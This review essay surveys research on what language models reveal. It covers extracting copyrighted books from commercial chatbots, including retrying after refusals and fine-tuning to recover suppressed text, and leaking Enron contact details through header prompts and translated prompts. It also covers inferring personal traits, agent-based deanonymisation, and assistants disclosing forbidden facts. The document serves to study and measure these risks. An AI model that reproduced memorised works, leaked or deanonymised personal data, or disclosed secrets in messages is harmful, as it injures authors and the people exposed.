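Ahmed and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each model, and recall for Gemini 2.5 Pro varied widely with the settings, so the table should not be read as a ranking of how much each model has memorised. GPT-4.1 scored low because it refused to continue past the end of the first chapter, after about 3,200 words of matching text. The team recovered more when they started again from the first sentence of each chapter and retried after refusals. GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later complied with an identical one, so a single refusal is weak evidence that the next attempt will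 fail.

The Harry Potter book was also unusually easy to extract. The team tried thirteen books, eleven of them in copyright in the United States, and most runs recovered 10% or less of the book. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced at least 94% of each of four books: the Harry Potter book, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Even these copies were not clean. For example, the output for *The Great Gatsby* had 97.5% recall but repeated long stretches of the novel.

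Ahmed and colleagues chose their books mostly from earlier work on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. In 2025, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues tested 50 books on 17 such models and found that some of the models had memorised entire books almost word for word. From a short opening, they reproduced nearly all of the first Harry Potter book with Llama 3.1 70B. Having the weights let them control how the model chose its words and get the same output every time. Customers of a commercial chat service don't have this control. Most of the books Ahmed and colleagues chose were ones that Llama had memorised heavily, so their results show that extraction is possible but not how common it is.

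The team told the four companies about the results on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. When that period ended, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

### What a long match proves

None of the four companies had disclosed whether these books were in its training data. Ahmed and colleagues use the models' output to infer whether they were. A model can memorise a text only by training on it, so if memorisation is the only plausible explanation for output that matches a book, the book must have been in the training data.

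This works only if the model could not plausibly have guessed the text, so the minimum block is 100 words, well above the usual 50 tokens. Even a model with an independent 80% chance of guessing each token would get 100 words in a row right only about once in eight trillion attempts. The blocks in the table are far longer than 100 words, and the prompt contained nothing from the book after the opening.

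The inference covers the matching passages but not necessarily the whole book, since a model could have learned a famous scene from websites that quote it. Ahmed and colleagues therefore limit their claim that a complete book was in the training data to the four books that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced almost in full.

As a negative control, the researchers tested *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published on 31 July 2025, months after all four models' training data ended. Every model failed the first phase, as expected, so the control never reached the second phase, where a false match would have to occur. The length of the blocks is therefore better protection against false positives than this control. *The Duchess War*, a novel from 2012, also failed the first phase with all four models, although the team had obtained it from Books3, the same widely circulated collection of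 pirated books as the others. The models may not have memorised it, or they may have needed a different opening.

### Copying in ordinary use

Few people ask a chatbot to recite a novel. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much existing text appears in responses to ordinary requests, such as a tutorial on changing a tyre or a satire about bad coffee. They gave 3,696 such prompts to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Because the training data was unknown, they searched for matches in 10 terabytes of web text collected up to March 2022.

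On average, 8% to 15% of a model's output consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that appeared word for word online. Factual writing overlapped at least three times as much as creative writing, and the average for encyclopedia entries exceeded 27%. Two collections of real conversations with older models gave similar rates.

Fifty characters is only about eight English words, and the strings included stock phrases such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Two comparisons help to separate memorized text from common phrasing. When people wrote stories, film reviews and explanations on the same subjects, the median overlap was zero for every kind of text. The film reviews averaged over 7%, largely because of plagiarism. Of the 135 reviews that overlapped the web text by 80% or more, 122 were copies of other reviews. Aerni and colleagues also asked the models for news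 articles about real events. The overlap was almost twice as high for events before the end of the training data as for later ones, which the training data could not have covered. Memorization therefore contributes a good deal to the overlap, though even the articles about later events contained many matching strings.

Long copies were rare. About 2.5% of the outputs contained a matching string of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. The longest included a 1,170-character passage from a Wikipedia article on black holes and several pieces of computer code. Adding an instruction not to reproduce existing text cut the Llama models' average overlap from about 16% to 6%, but the models tested still occasionally produced matching strings of 600 to 700 characters.

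### The claim of 85–90%

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) report much more copying than Ahmed and colleagues found in most of their runs. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 and tested them on 81 books by 47 authors. They say the models reproduced up to 85–90% of books that were not in the fine-tuning data.

1. They cut each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarise every excerpt at about half its length, keeping the characters' names and the order of events.
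2. They fine-tuned a model to turn such summaries back into the original text. In the main experiment all the examples came from novels by Haruki Murakami.
3. They gave the fine-tuned model summaries of excerpts from another author's book and collected 100 answers to each.
4. They marked every run of five or more words that an answer shared with any part of that book, leaving out five-word runs that were already in the summary.

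The score, called book memorization coverage, is the percentage of the book's words marked for at least one answer. It averaged 48.5% for models fine-tuned on Murakami and tested on other authors. GPT-4o averaged 7.4% before fine-tuning.

Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that this score is not a valid measure of memorisation. Cooper, who worked on the study by Ahmed and colleagues, says that people involved in or considering copyright lawsuits had been asking about the paper by Liu and colleagues as possible evidence.

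One objection is that five words are too few to count as a match. The usual minimum is about 37, and a run like "two cups on the table" could come from anyone. In an example from Ahmed and colleagues, GPT-4.1 wrote its own version of a scene from *A Game of Thrones*, and its near-verbatim recall for the book was zero. Yet its version and the book both contain "A shadow emerged from the", which would count as a match under the five-word rule. Generating 100 answers per excerpt makes such coincidences more likely, because it produces about 100 times as much text as the book contains. According to Cooper, 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model scored between 20% and 51%, even though no single answer shared more than 20 consecutive words with the excerpt it was supposed to reproduce.

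Cooper's other main objection is that the prompt may leak the answer, because a summary of a passage is full of cues. Cooper imagines a book with the sentence "That night, Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" and a summary in which a hobbit named Frodo, together with his companion Sam, decides late one night to go down to the marsh. A competent model could write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" from the summary alone. Removing five-word overlaps doesn't help, because the summary and the sentence share no five-word sequence. The risk is greater for GPT-4o, since the published code also instructs the model to use every sentence of the summary in order.

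A negative control with a book published after the models' training data ended would measure both problems. Liu and colleagues did not run one.

### Why the 19.4% matters

As a different control, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on machine-written stories instead of real novels and then tested them on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Their conference abstract described the result as "near-zero extraction", and they concluded that the high scores after training on novels came from memory and not from practice at expanding summaries.

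But GPT-4o's coverage of the novel in this control was 19.4%. Cooper objects to treating the same score as negligible in a control and as evidence that a model memorised a fifth of a book in the main experiment. Fine-tuning on stories unrelated to Atwood's novel had tripled the score from 6.3%, but the longest passage GPT-4o copied in a single answer stayed at 18 words. The extra coverage must therefore have come from short matches, and practice at turning summaries into prose would produce more of them whether or not the model had memorised the book.

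The 19.4% is not a pure false positive rate either, because GPT-4o had very probably seen *The Handmaid's Tale* in training. After the same fine-tuning on machine-written stories, Gemini 2.5 Pro copied a 64-word passage from the novel and DeepSeek-V3.1 copied a 90-word passage, both too long to be coincidences. Short matches in the control could be either memorized text or coincidences, and only a test with a book the model had not seen could show how many are coincidences.

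### What Liu and colleagues have added

Liu and colleagues do not seem to have published a separate reply, but the current version of their paper contains three analyses that bear on Cooper's objections, including a breakdown of match lengths that Cooper had said was missing. The control is also no longer called "near-zero" in the abstract.

In the experiment with Murakami's novels, most of the coverage came from short matches. Of the covered words, 76.6% were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Since average coverage was 48.5%, the long runs account for roughly 3% of the average book.

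A test for coincidence compared answers written for one book with the text of an unrelated book. The answers covered an average of 11.1% of it, much less than in the main results, so chance overlap can't explain most of the coverage. But 11.1% is more than GPT-4o's average of 7.4% before fine-tuning, so that earlier figure is not evidence of memorisation. The test also can't detect leakage through the prompt, because the summaries described a different book from the one being compared.

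To test for leakage, Liu and colleagues checked whether summaries that overlap more with their excerpts lead to more copying. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, they correlated four measures of overlap with the longest run of words the model copied. All the correlations were close to zero, the highest being 0.08. This is good evidence that the summaries did not produce the long matches, but Cooper had never claimed that they did. The disputed matches are the short ones, which the test mostly leaves out because it uses only the longest match in each set of 100 answers.

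### The passages nobody disputes

Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine. The longest in a single answer exceeded 460 words, and a summary half as long as the excerpt could not supply that much exact wording. For a few books, long runs make up much of the coverage. GPT-4o's coverage of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* was 91.9%, and runs of 50 or more words account for 68.9% of the book. Such runs account for 43.6% of *The Hunger Games* and the same share of *Twilight*. The claim that a fine-tuned model can reproduce most of a book therefore holds for *Coraline* even under the much stricter rule of counting only these runs. A reader would still need the original to find the copied passages among the 100 answers and put them in order.

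Some of the matching passages came from a different part of the book than the one the summary described, which is further evidence that their wording didn't leak from the summary. These made up 39.9% of GPT-4o's matches of more than 20 words, 21.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 14.3% of DeepSeek-V3.1's.

Liu and colleagues also compared three stages of one model, Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta publishes as both a base model and a chat model. The base model's coverage reached 92.0%. The chat model scored between 10.5% and 24.5%, not far above what coincidence would produce, but fine-tuning it on Murakami raised the scores to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The short matches inflate all these figures, but they can hardly explain such a large fall and recovery. Chat training evidently made the books harder to extract without removing them from the model.

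This kind of test costs much more than asking for a book outright. Cooper estimates that the answers from GPT-4o alone cost at least $11,500, or about $140 per book, whereas Ahmed and colleagues spent $2.44 to get three quarters of a Harry Potter novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test also requires a copy of the book, because the summaries come from the text. A publisher could therefore use it to check its own titles, but it wouldn't help someone trying to read a novel without paying for it.

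The long passages don't show where the models learned the books. Liu and colleagues searched two large collections of web text for the 50 longest passages from each book. About 90% of the passages over 150 words had no exact match, which they present as evidence that the companies trained on complete copies, probably pirated. But when they ignored capitalization and punctuation, only about 13% had no match. Most of the long passages were on the web in nearly the same form, so a model could have learned them there. The stronger evidence for complete copies, though circumstantial, is that 80 of the 81 books are in Books3 or Library Genesis, another large collection of pirated books.

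## Email addresses and phone numbers from the Enron messages

To check whether a model has leaked contact details, a tester needs a list of the real email addresses and phone numbers in its training data. A run of 100 words that matches a novel is almost certainly a copy, but contact details are too short to identify as copies by their length. An email address takes only a few tokens, and a North American phone number has ten digits.

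Researchers often get this list from the Enron corpus, the public email archive that Hayes and colleagues also used. Zhou, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and Analyzing Entity-level Memorization in Large Language Models*, report that it holds over 500,000 messages from about 150 users. The corpus is full of real people's contact details, and the Pile includes a processed copy. GPT-Neo, Pythia and GPT-J were therefore trained on it. GPT-J has 6 billion weights, and some studies count it as the largest GPT-Neo. According to Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, no other public corpus is both rich in real personal details and part of a known training set. Much of the evidence about contact details therefore comes from one company's email.

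### Real addresses among invented ones

Makhlouf and colleagues built their ground truth from values that appear both in the original corpus and in the Pile's copy, because the processing had removed some. This left 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers. They then tested seven models, with between 70 million and 6 billion weights, using three styles of prompt:

- **Blank header:** the lines that begin an email, such as "From:", "To:" and "Subject:", with nothing filled in.
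- **Targeted request:** a sentence that leads up to a contact detail, for example one ending "please send an email to".
- **Real opening:** the first twelve words of a training email that contains an address or number in the ground truth.

In each run, one model received 5,000 prompts of one style and sampled up to 256 tokens after each. Three runs for every combination of model and style gave 63 runs and 315,000 outputs. The team searched only the text the model added, so a value in the prompt could not count as a leak. They counted each value once per run, however often the model wrote it.

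Given targeted requests, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model wrote an average of 1,632 different strings per run that looked like email addresses, but only 27 were verified values from the ground truth. Of 939 strings that looked like phone numbers, 15 were verified. Counting every string in the right format would have overstated the verified leaks about sixtyfold.

Unverified counts also vary a lot between studies. Zeng and colleagues, who wrote the targeted requests, had reported 245 addresses from the same model and number of prompts. The two teams sampled the model's text differently, and Makhlouf and colleagues mixed the requests for addresses with those for phone numbers.

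The table gives the average number of verified email addresses per run for the four models that leaked most. The three smallest models never averaged more than 15.

| Model | Blank header | Targeted request | Real opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million weights | 88 | 3 | 75 |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | 172 | 27 | 163 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 263 | 18 | 184 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 374 | 114 | 413 |

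Asking for an address in a natural sentence worked worst. The blank header, which anyone could type, drew 374 real addresses from GPT-J, nearly as many as the openings of real messages did. The difference is within the variation between runs. Makhlouf and colleagues suggest that the header works because it looks like the start of the emails in the training data. For phone numbers, the real openings worked better than the blank header, with GPT-J producing 180 verified numbers per run compared with 76.

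Larger models also wrote a higher proportion of real addresses. With the blank header, 0.3% of the address-like strings from the smallest Pythia model were verified, and 7.5% of those from GPT-J. Even so, someone reading GPT-J's output without the ground truth would see about twelve unverified addresses for every verified one.

### Which details come out

Across all 63 runs, the models produced 1,843 different verified email addresses and 1,091 verified phone numbers. Makhlouf and colleagues sorted these by how often each occurs in the training data.

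| Times in the training data | Addresses in the data | Recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 3 | 0.2% |
| 2–3 | 23,173 | 76 | 0.3% |
| 4–5 | 15,864 | 49 | 0.3% |
| 6–13 | 28,192 | 189 | 0.7% |
| 14–49 | 13,232 | 335 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 1,191 | 26.9% |

An address that occurred at least 50 times was about 160 times as likely to leak as one that occurred once. The risk hardly changed up to 13 occurrences and then climbed steeply. Ordinary email use can produce high counts, because an address in a signature appears in every message its owner sends and every reply that quotes one. Phone numbers showed a similar pattern, with the leak rate rising from 1.4% for those that occurred once to 26.3% for those that occurred at least 46 times.

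These percentages pool results from all seven models and all three prompt styles. They are useful for comparing rare addresses with common ones, but they don't give the chance that a particular model will reveal a particular person's address.

### Why the verified count is a lower bound

Makhlouf and colleagues' check would count a real address that a model reproduced from another part of the Pile as invented, because the ground truth covers only the Enron messages. More prompts would also have found more addresses, since no model averaged more than 413 in a run but the runs together found 1,843.

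The verified count is a lower bound on the real contact details that the models produced, but not on those they memorised. A model that has learned Enron's address format can combine a common first name and surname and guess a real employee's address. Phone numbers may be even easier to guess, because numbers in one office often share their first six digits, which leaves only 10,000 possible endings. This might be one reason the models recovered phone numbers more often than addresses among details that occur only once. All seven models were trained on the Pile, so the study has no negative control to measure how often such guesses are correct.

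The check also does not test whether the model linked an email address or phone number to the right person. A real phone number next to an invented name counts as verified, although it reveals much less than the same number next to its owner's name.

### Guessing an address from a name

Researchers knew early on that models might be constructing addresses instead of remembering them. In 2022, Huang, Shao and Chang distinguished memorisation, in which a model reproduces an address after the text that preceded it in training, from association, in which it produces the address when given only the owner's name. They found that models were better at memorisation, and that recovery rates rose substantially when a test could exploit naming conventions.

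Two studies from 2023 extended this work. ProPILE, by Kim and colleagues, tested association with prompts that give some of a person's details and ask for another. Both careful wording and computer-tuned prompts increased disclosure. Lukas and colleagues classified the kinds of attack and tested two defences: removing personal details from the training text, and training with differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the model. Some leakage persisted under each defence.

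Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that such tests often mistake guessing for memory. A prompt that contains a person's name already contains most of a typical address, so they propose measuring how much of the target the prompt gives away:

c = LCS(target, prompt) / |target|

LCS is the length of the longest common substring, the longest unbroken run of characters that appears in both the prompt and the target, and |target| is the length of the target. The calculation ignores capitals, spaces and punctuation. A value of 0 means the two have no characters in common, and 1 means the whole target is in the prompt.

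For an email address, the overlap is the average of the overlaps for the parts before and after the @ sign, weighted by length and leaving out the ending such as ".com". For example, suppose the prompt is "The email of Dana Whitlock is" and the address is the invented dana.whitlock@fernmoor.example. The part before the @ sign has 12 letters, and all of them appear in the prompt in one run. The word "fernmoor" has 8 letters, and its longest run in common with the prompt is a single letter. The overlap is (12 + 1) / (12 + 8) = 0.65. The table shows how the overlap changes with the prompt and the address.

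| Prompt | Address | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| The email of Dana Whitlock is | dana.whitlock@fernmoor.example | 0.65 |
| The email of Dana Whitlock of Fernmoor is | dana.whitlock@fernmoor.example | 1.00 |
| The email of Dana Whitlock is | dw417@fernmoor.example | 0.15 |

A model could easily construct the address in the second row. The address in the third row would be hard to produce without memorization, because nothing in the prompt suggests "417".

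### Recovery in 32 languages

Luo and colleagues applied this measure to mGPT, a family of multilingual models trained on mC4, a public collection of web text. They first gave each model the 100 tokens that preceded an email address or phone number in the training data. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, completed 1.08% of the addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers.

The average overlap was 0.90 for the addresses the model completed and 0.50 for those it missed. When Luo and colleagues kept only the prompts with an overlap below 0.5, recovery fell to nearly zero in all 32 languages. Many of the prompts that recovered phone numbers already contained a fax number or neighbouring extension that differed from the target by only a digit or two.

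When the prompt contained little more than the person's name, mGPT almost never succeeded. About 80% of the addresses it recovered were Gmail addresses, usually with the owner's name before the @ sign. The few phone numbers it recovered all came from Russian-language prompts that also included the person's email address, which contained the digits of the phone number.

The most persuasive evidence is a negative control in which Luo and colleagues repeated the tests on 16,826 examples from outside the training set, after removing any address that also occurred in it. At each level of overlap, mGPT recovered almost the same share of these unseen details as of those it had trained on. Most of its successes therefore didn't depend on having seen the address.

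A few had little overlap. The largest model completed one address in a Belarusian text with an overlap of 0 and one phone number in an English text with an overlap of 0.20. These may be genuine memorisation, and the low threshold makes them easy to find.

The measure is less useful for showing that a model has *not* memorised something. Many people's addresses contain their names, so a model may have memorised an address that it could also have guessed. Leaving out all the prompts with high overlap removes these cases without showing whether the model memorised the address. The negative control gives a better estimate of how much memorisation contributes, because it compares seen and unseen addresses with the same overlap.

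### Do the results for mGPT apply to other models?

There are reasons to doubt that they do. The two larger mGPT models cover 61 languages, so they may store less about any one person than an English model of similar size. Luo and colleagues also don't sort their results by how often an address occurs in the training data. If most of the addresses they tested were rare, Makhlouf and colleagues' figures suggest that recovery would be very low with or without cues.

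Luo and colleagues ran a smaller test of GPT-J on the Enron messages. GPT-J completed 333 addresses, or 0.95%, when given the preceding text. The average overlap was 0.77 for these and 0.55 for the rest, a smaller gap than with mGPT. The paper doesn't report how many of the 333 fall below a low overlap threshold or compare the results with those for unseen addresses, so the near-zero result for mGPT hasn't yet been shown to hold for GPT-J.

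An experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests that memory matters more for the Enron messages. They gave models details of a message, such as its date, sender and content, and asked for a missing one, such as the recipient. They left out messages where the prompt already contained the answer. Like Ozdayi and colleagues, they put a computer-tuned prompt in front of the text. With the best prompt, a model trained on the Pile recovered 9.04% of the missing details. OPT and LLaMA models of about the same size as GPT-J recovered at most 0.4%. OPT's training data included parts of the Pile but not the Enron messages, and LLaMA's developer doesn't mention using them. Any regularities the tuned prompt had picked up should have helped OPT and LLaMA too. The experiment tested message fields rather than contact details specifically, so it doesn't show how many addresses a model could guess.

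The blank header contains no name or company, so it reveals almost nothing by Luo and colleagues' overlap measure, yet GPT-J produced 374 real addresses from it. GPT-J may have generated a name first and then built the address from that name. The overlap measure would miss that name because it covers only the prompt. In that case, GPT-J would have memorised who worked at Enron, but not necessarily their addresses. Frequently repeated addresses would still come out most often, because their owners' names are also likely to be common in the messages. Running the blank header on a model that had never seen the messages would help to separate general guessing from knowledge of Enron, but neither team reports doing so.

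Luo and colleagues also tried prompts without any personal cues, such as a request to list some personal email addresses. Across 32 languages, the largest mGPT model produced 140 real addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers. In each case, about 0.3% of the candidates it wrote were real. They call this leakage negligible, partly because the output often included generic addresses such as those starting with "info@". Makhlouf and colleagues would presumably count the same values as leaks, since the two groups disagree more about what counts as a leak than about what models output.

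### Whether a correct guess is a leak

Makhlouf and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have produced a verified address by following a pattern rather than reproducing it from its training data, but they argue that a real person's contact details are exposed either way. This is right from the person's point of view, since unwanted messages are equally unwelcome in both cases.

A guessed address reveals less than a memorised one, because someone who knows a person's name and employer can try the usual address formats without a language model. The model's guess also doesn't confirm that the address exists, and most of the address-like strings in these experiments were not in the ground truth. The user could not have worked out a memorised address such as dw417@fernmoor.example from the person's name and employer.

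The remedy also depends on whether the model memorised an address or guessed it, because deleting an address from the training data doesn't stop a model from guessing it. A study that counts guesses as memorised text could therefore make deletion look useless, or lead a developer to edit a model to remove an address that was never stored in it. Luo and colleagues similarly criticise existing methods for editing personal details out of models, because these methods start from a list of leaked details without checking whether the model had memorised them.

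### Prompts in another language

Most of these tests use prompts in the same language as the training text. Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, tested whether a model can reveal details from an English text when prompted with a translation. They took passages leading up to an email address, phone number or Twitter handle from the web-page part of the Pile, and had a language model translate them into French, German, Italian and Spanish. To check that the translations were new, they searched the web for 200 translations per type of detail and found no matches.

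They also had a language model paraphrase the English passages and told it to keep names, dates and web addresses unchanged. The table gives the number of email addresses, out of 4,695, that three of the seven models completed correctly.

| Model | English original | French translation | English paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion weights | 726 | 121 | 226 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 329 | 195 | 78 |
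| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 328 | 210 | 123 |

Translating the prompts reduced the number of addresses and phone numbers recovered in every case, but never to zero. GPT-J, trained mainly on English, produced a sixth as many addresses from the French prompts as from the English ones, while the multilingual models Llama and Qwen produced about 60% as many. Phone numbers fell more sharply, from 495 in English to 18 in French for GPT-J and from 388 to 111 for Llama.

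Nazare and colleagues conclude that multilingual models link a memorised fact to its meaning, so a faithful translation can make them reveal it. As evidence, they note that Llama and Qwen leaked less after an English paraphrase than after a translation. They also found that, for email addresses, the models' internal activity was more similar between an original and its translation than between an original and its paraphrase.

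Another explanation is that names and companies usually stay the same in translation, so a model that understands French could use them as cues to construct an address, just as it would in English. Nazare and colleagues don't measure overlap or test the models on unseen passages. Their strongest results are for Llama and Qwen, whose developers haven't confirmed that these passages were in the training data. GPT-J was certainly trained on the Pile, but it recovered far fewer addresses from translations.

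The paraphrases are some evidence against this explanation. If names alone were enough, a paraphrase that kept them should have worked about as well as a translation. But the paraphrases also changed the order of the people and organisations, and may have moved the words that signal an address comes next. A fairer test would keep the end of each passage in place and replace the names, in both languages.

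Whichever explanation is right, testing only in English can miss some of what a multilingual model will reveal, and translating the prompts takes little effort. The language of the training text may also matter. Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025), in *The Model's Language Matters*, further trained small models on medical sentences in four languages and prompted them with five words at a time. The Italian model reproduced more than 8,000 different pieces of its training text, while the English one reproduced fewer than 1,000. But each language had its own starting model, so the difference may come from the models rather than the languages.

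## Personal facts a model infers or tells the wrong person

Extraction tests miss two kinds of privacy harm. A model may infer something about a person that they never stated, or it may pass a fact from its context to someone who shouldn't have it.

### Guessing personal facts from comments

GPT-4 inferred that someone lived in Melbourne from an online comment complaining about an intersection where they always get stuck waiting for a "hook turn". The comment named no city, but drivers make this manoeuvre mainly in Melbourne. The example comes from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), which tested nine models on 520 public Reddit profiles. Each prompt contained one person's comments and asked for three guesses at each attribute, such as age, sex, location, occupation or income.

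The Reddit users had not supplied the true answers, so the researchers read the profiles themselves and labeled them with what they could infer, rating their certainty and the difficulty of each inference. They could see which forum each comment came from, which the models could not, and could use a search engine for the hardest cases. After they dropped the labels they were unsure about, 1,066 remained.

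GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5% of these labels, and at least one of its three guesses matched 95.2%. It got 86.2% of locations right, although it had to name the place without a list of options. Its 97.8% for sex is less impressive because random guessing would get about half right, and its 62.5% for income is based on only 40 labels, so the margin of error is about 15 points. People spent about 112 hours on the labelling. Staab and colleagues estimate that the model was 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster, which would cut the time to about half an hour.

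These scores measure agreement with a careful reader. If a user lied about their age, the reader and GPT-4 would probably both infer the false age, and GPT-4's answer would count as correct. The labels cover only what a reader could infer, so 85.5% is not the chance that GPT-4 can infer a random user's age or income. However, GPT-4 did infer many of the 51 facts that the readers could get only from the forum names.

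The models might have seen the comments in training, so the team checked for memorised text and found only a few common web addresses and quotations. The models therefore probably inferred the personal facts.

Deleting the obvious clues only partly prevented GPT-4 from inferring personal facts. When a commercial tool blanked out places, names, ages, dates and similar details, the model's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86% to about 55%. Across the attributes that the tool covers, the model's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% on the easiest facts, but only from 77.9% to 64.2% at the middle level of difficulty, where the clues are more often in slang or circumstances.

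All these models are now old. Makhlouf and colleagues tested ten open-weight models, some of them much newer, on 525 synthetic texts that Staab's team had published in place of the real profiles. Within the Llama 2 and Qwen3 families, the larger model inferred more. Across families, size did not reliably predict performance. For example, Gemma 4 12B did better than the larger Qwen3 14B. But Gemma 4 12B also graded the free-text answers, including its own, so that comparison needs an independent grader.

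### Putting names to pseudonymous accounts

A few attributes can be enough to identify someone who writes under a pseudonym. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, could do this by searching the web. They chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the team could check the agent's answers. A model summarised each user's comments, and the team removed names, account handles and other direct identifiers before giving the summary to the agent.

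The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for 86. Its precision, the share of the names it gave that were right, was therefore 90%. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

People who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to stay anonymous, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still be similar for other accounts. Even if it is, precision would fall as the agent identified fewer people correctly. If it found only a tenth as many careful users and still made 25 wrong guesses, fewer than half of the names it gave would be right.

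In a larger experiment, the team tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. Their program summarised each account, picked out the 100 most similar to a given profile, and had language models choose the best match and rate their confidence. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of the matches were right, the program found 45.1% of the accounts. It found 4.4% without the models' comparison of candidates, and an older method that compares lists of attributes such as employers and cities found 0.1%. Every profile had a true match among the candidates, which a real investigator could not count on.

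People who write more are easier to identify. When the team split each film fan's Reddit activity into two artificial accounts, they could, at 90% precision, link the accounts of 3.1% of those who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

### What it means to keep a fact private

In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue that a model preserves privacy only if it reveals private information in the right contexts and to the right people. To check this, a tester has to know what the secret is, who already knows it, and where those people may discuss it. In one example, Alice texts her friends Bob and Charlie about her divorce, and Bob then discusses it with Charlie. Deleting everything Alice wrote would still leave the divorce in Bob's messages. Bob's message to Charlie isn't a breach,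 since Alice told them both, but the same message to Alice's employer probably would be.

The argument draws on contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It describes a flow of information by five features: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes. A flow is proper if it follows the norms of its social setting, and changing any one feature can make it improper. A patient's history may properly go from the patient to a doctor, but not from the doctor to an insurance company for marketing. ("Context" in the theory's name means this social setting, not the text supplied to a model.)

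Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people wrote for public use. That would reduce what a model can leak from its weights, but an assistant program also receives the private facts its tasks require at run time.

### Turning the theory into a prompt test

To test a model for improper disclosure, the tester puts two facts in its context, one that the recipient of a message needs and one that the recipient should not learn, and asks the model to write the message. Suppose an assistant's stored notes about an invented employee, Tomasz, include these:

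- He will be in hospital from 12 to 16 March.
- He has a job interview with a rival firm on 20 March.

The task is to write to Tomasz's manager asking for leave for the hospital stay. The message must give the dates in the first note and must not mention the interview. A message that contains both facts fails on privacy. Leaving out both avoids the leak, but Tomasz would not get his leave without the dates.

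The tester can then ask for a message to the rival firm confirming the interview. This time the message must include the interview date and leave out the hospital stay. A model that always withholds medical details, or always withholds job applications, will fail one of the two tasks.

As a negative control, the tester deletes the forbidden note and repeats the task. If the model still mentioned an interview on 20 March, it would be guessing, but this should be very rare with such a specific fact. Lucky guesses are therefore a smaller problem here than in tests for memorised email addresses. False positives are more likely to occur when the tester forbids something that many people would be happy to share.

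### Secrets in meeting summaries

An early test of this kind was ConfAIde, which Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues (2023) describe in *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* Its most realistic part uses 20 invented meeting transcripts. Three colleagues discuss a secret about a fourth, such as a surprise birthday party, and agree that she must not find out. They also mention something everyone needs to know, such as a deadline. The fourth colleague then joins, and the model is instructed to write a summary for everyone who attended and to protect privacy.

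| Model | Leaked the secret | Omitted the needed fact | Made either error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 39% | 10% | 42% |
| ChatGPT | 57% | 27% | 74% |
| InstructGPT | 9% | 64% | 68% |

InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, has by far the lowest leak rate in the first column, but it made more errors overall than GPT-4 because it usually left out the fact that everyone needed. The averages don't show how unreliable the models were. When GPT-4 summarized each transcript ten times, it leaked the secret at least once for 80% of the transcripts.

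Another part of the test has 270 short stories in which one character knows a friend's secret and has some reason to reveal it to a third person. The model writes what the character should say. Mireshghallah and colleagues searched the answers for the friend's name, and also gave each answer to a second model to see whether it could tell whose secret it was. The two checks agreed closely for GPT-4, finding leaks in 22% and 20% of the stories. For ChatGPT the name search found leaks in 93%. (A story counted if any of ten answers leaked.)

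ChatGPT was wrong only 4% of the time when asked whether sharing the secret would be acceptable. A tester who asked just about privacy norms would therefore have missed the leaks that appeared when ChatGPT had to write something.

### Assistants that remember their users

Many assistants now keep notes on their users from one conversation to the next, so a single prompt can contain far more than one secret. Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, created ten fictional people with an average of 147 recorded facts each. The models wrote messages for about 46 tasks per person, such as applying for a loan or describing symptoms to a hospital. On average a task required about 7 of the facts and forbade about 84. The violation rate is

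facts leaked at least once where forbidden / facts forbidden in at least one task

and completeness is the average share of the required facts that a message contained. The table gives the results for five of the eight models, with five messages per task.

| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.4% | 59.1% |
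| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-4o leaked the least but also shared the fewest of the facts the task required. Some of the leaks were hard to excuse. One message negotiating a lease with a landlord disclosed that the tenant's nursing licence had been suspended, and another to a hospital emergency department mentioned a withheld bonus.

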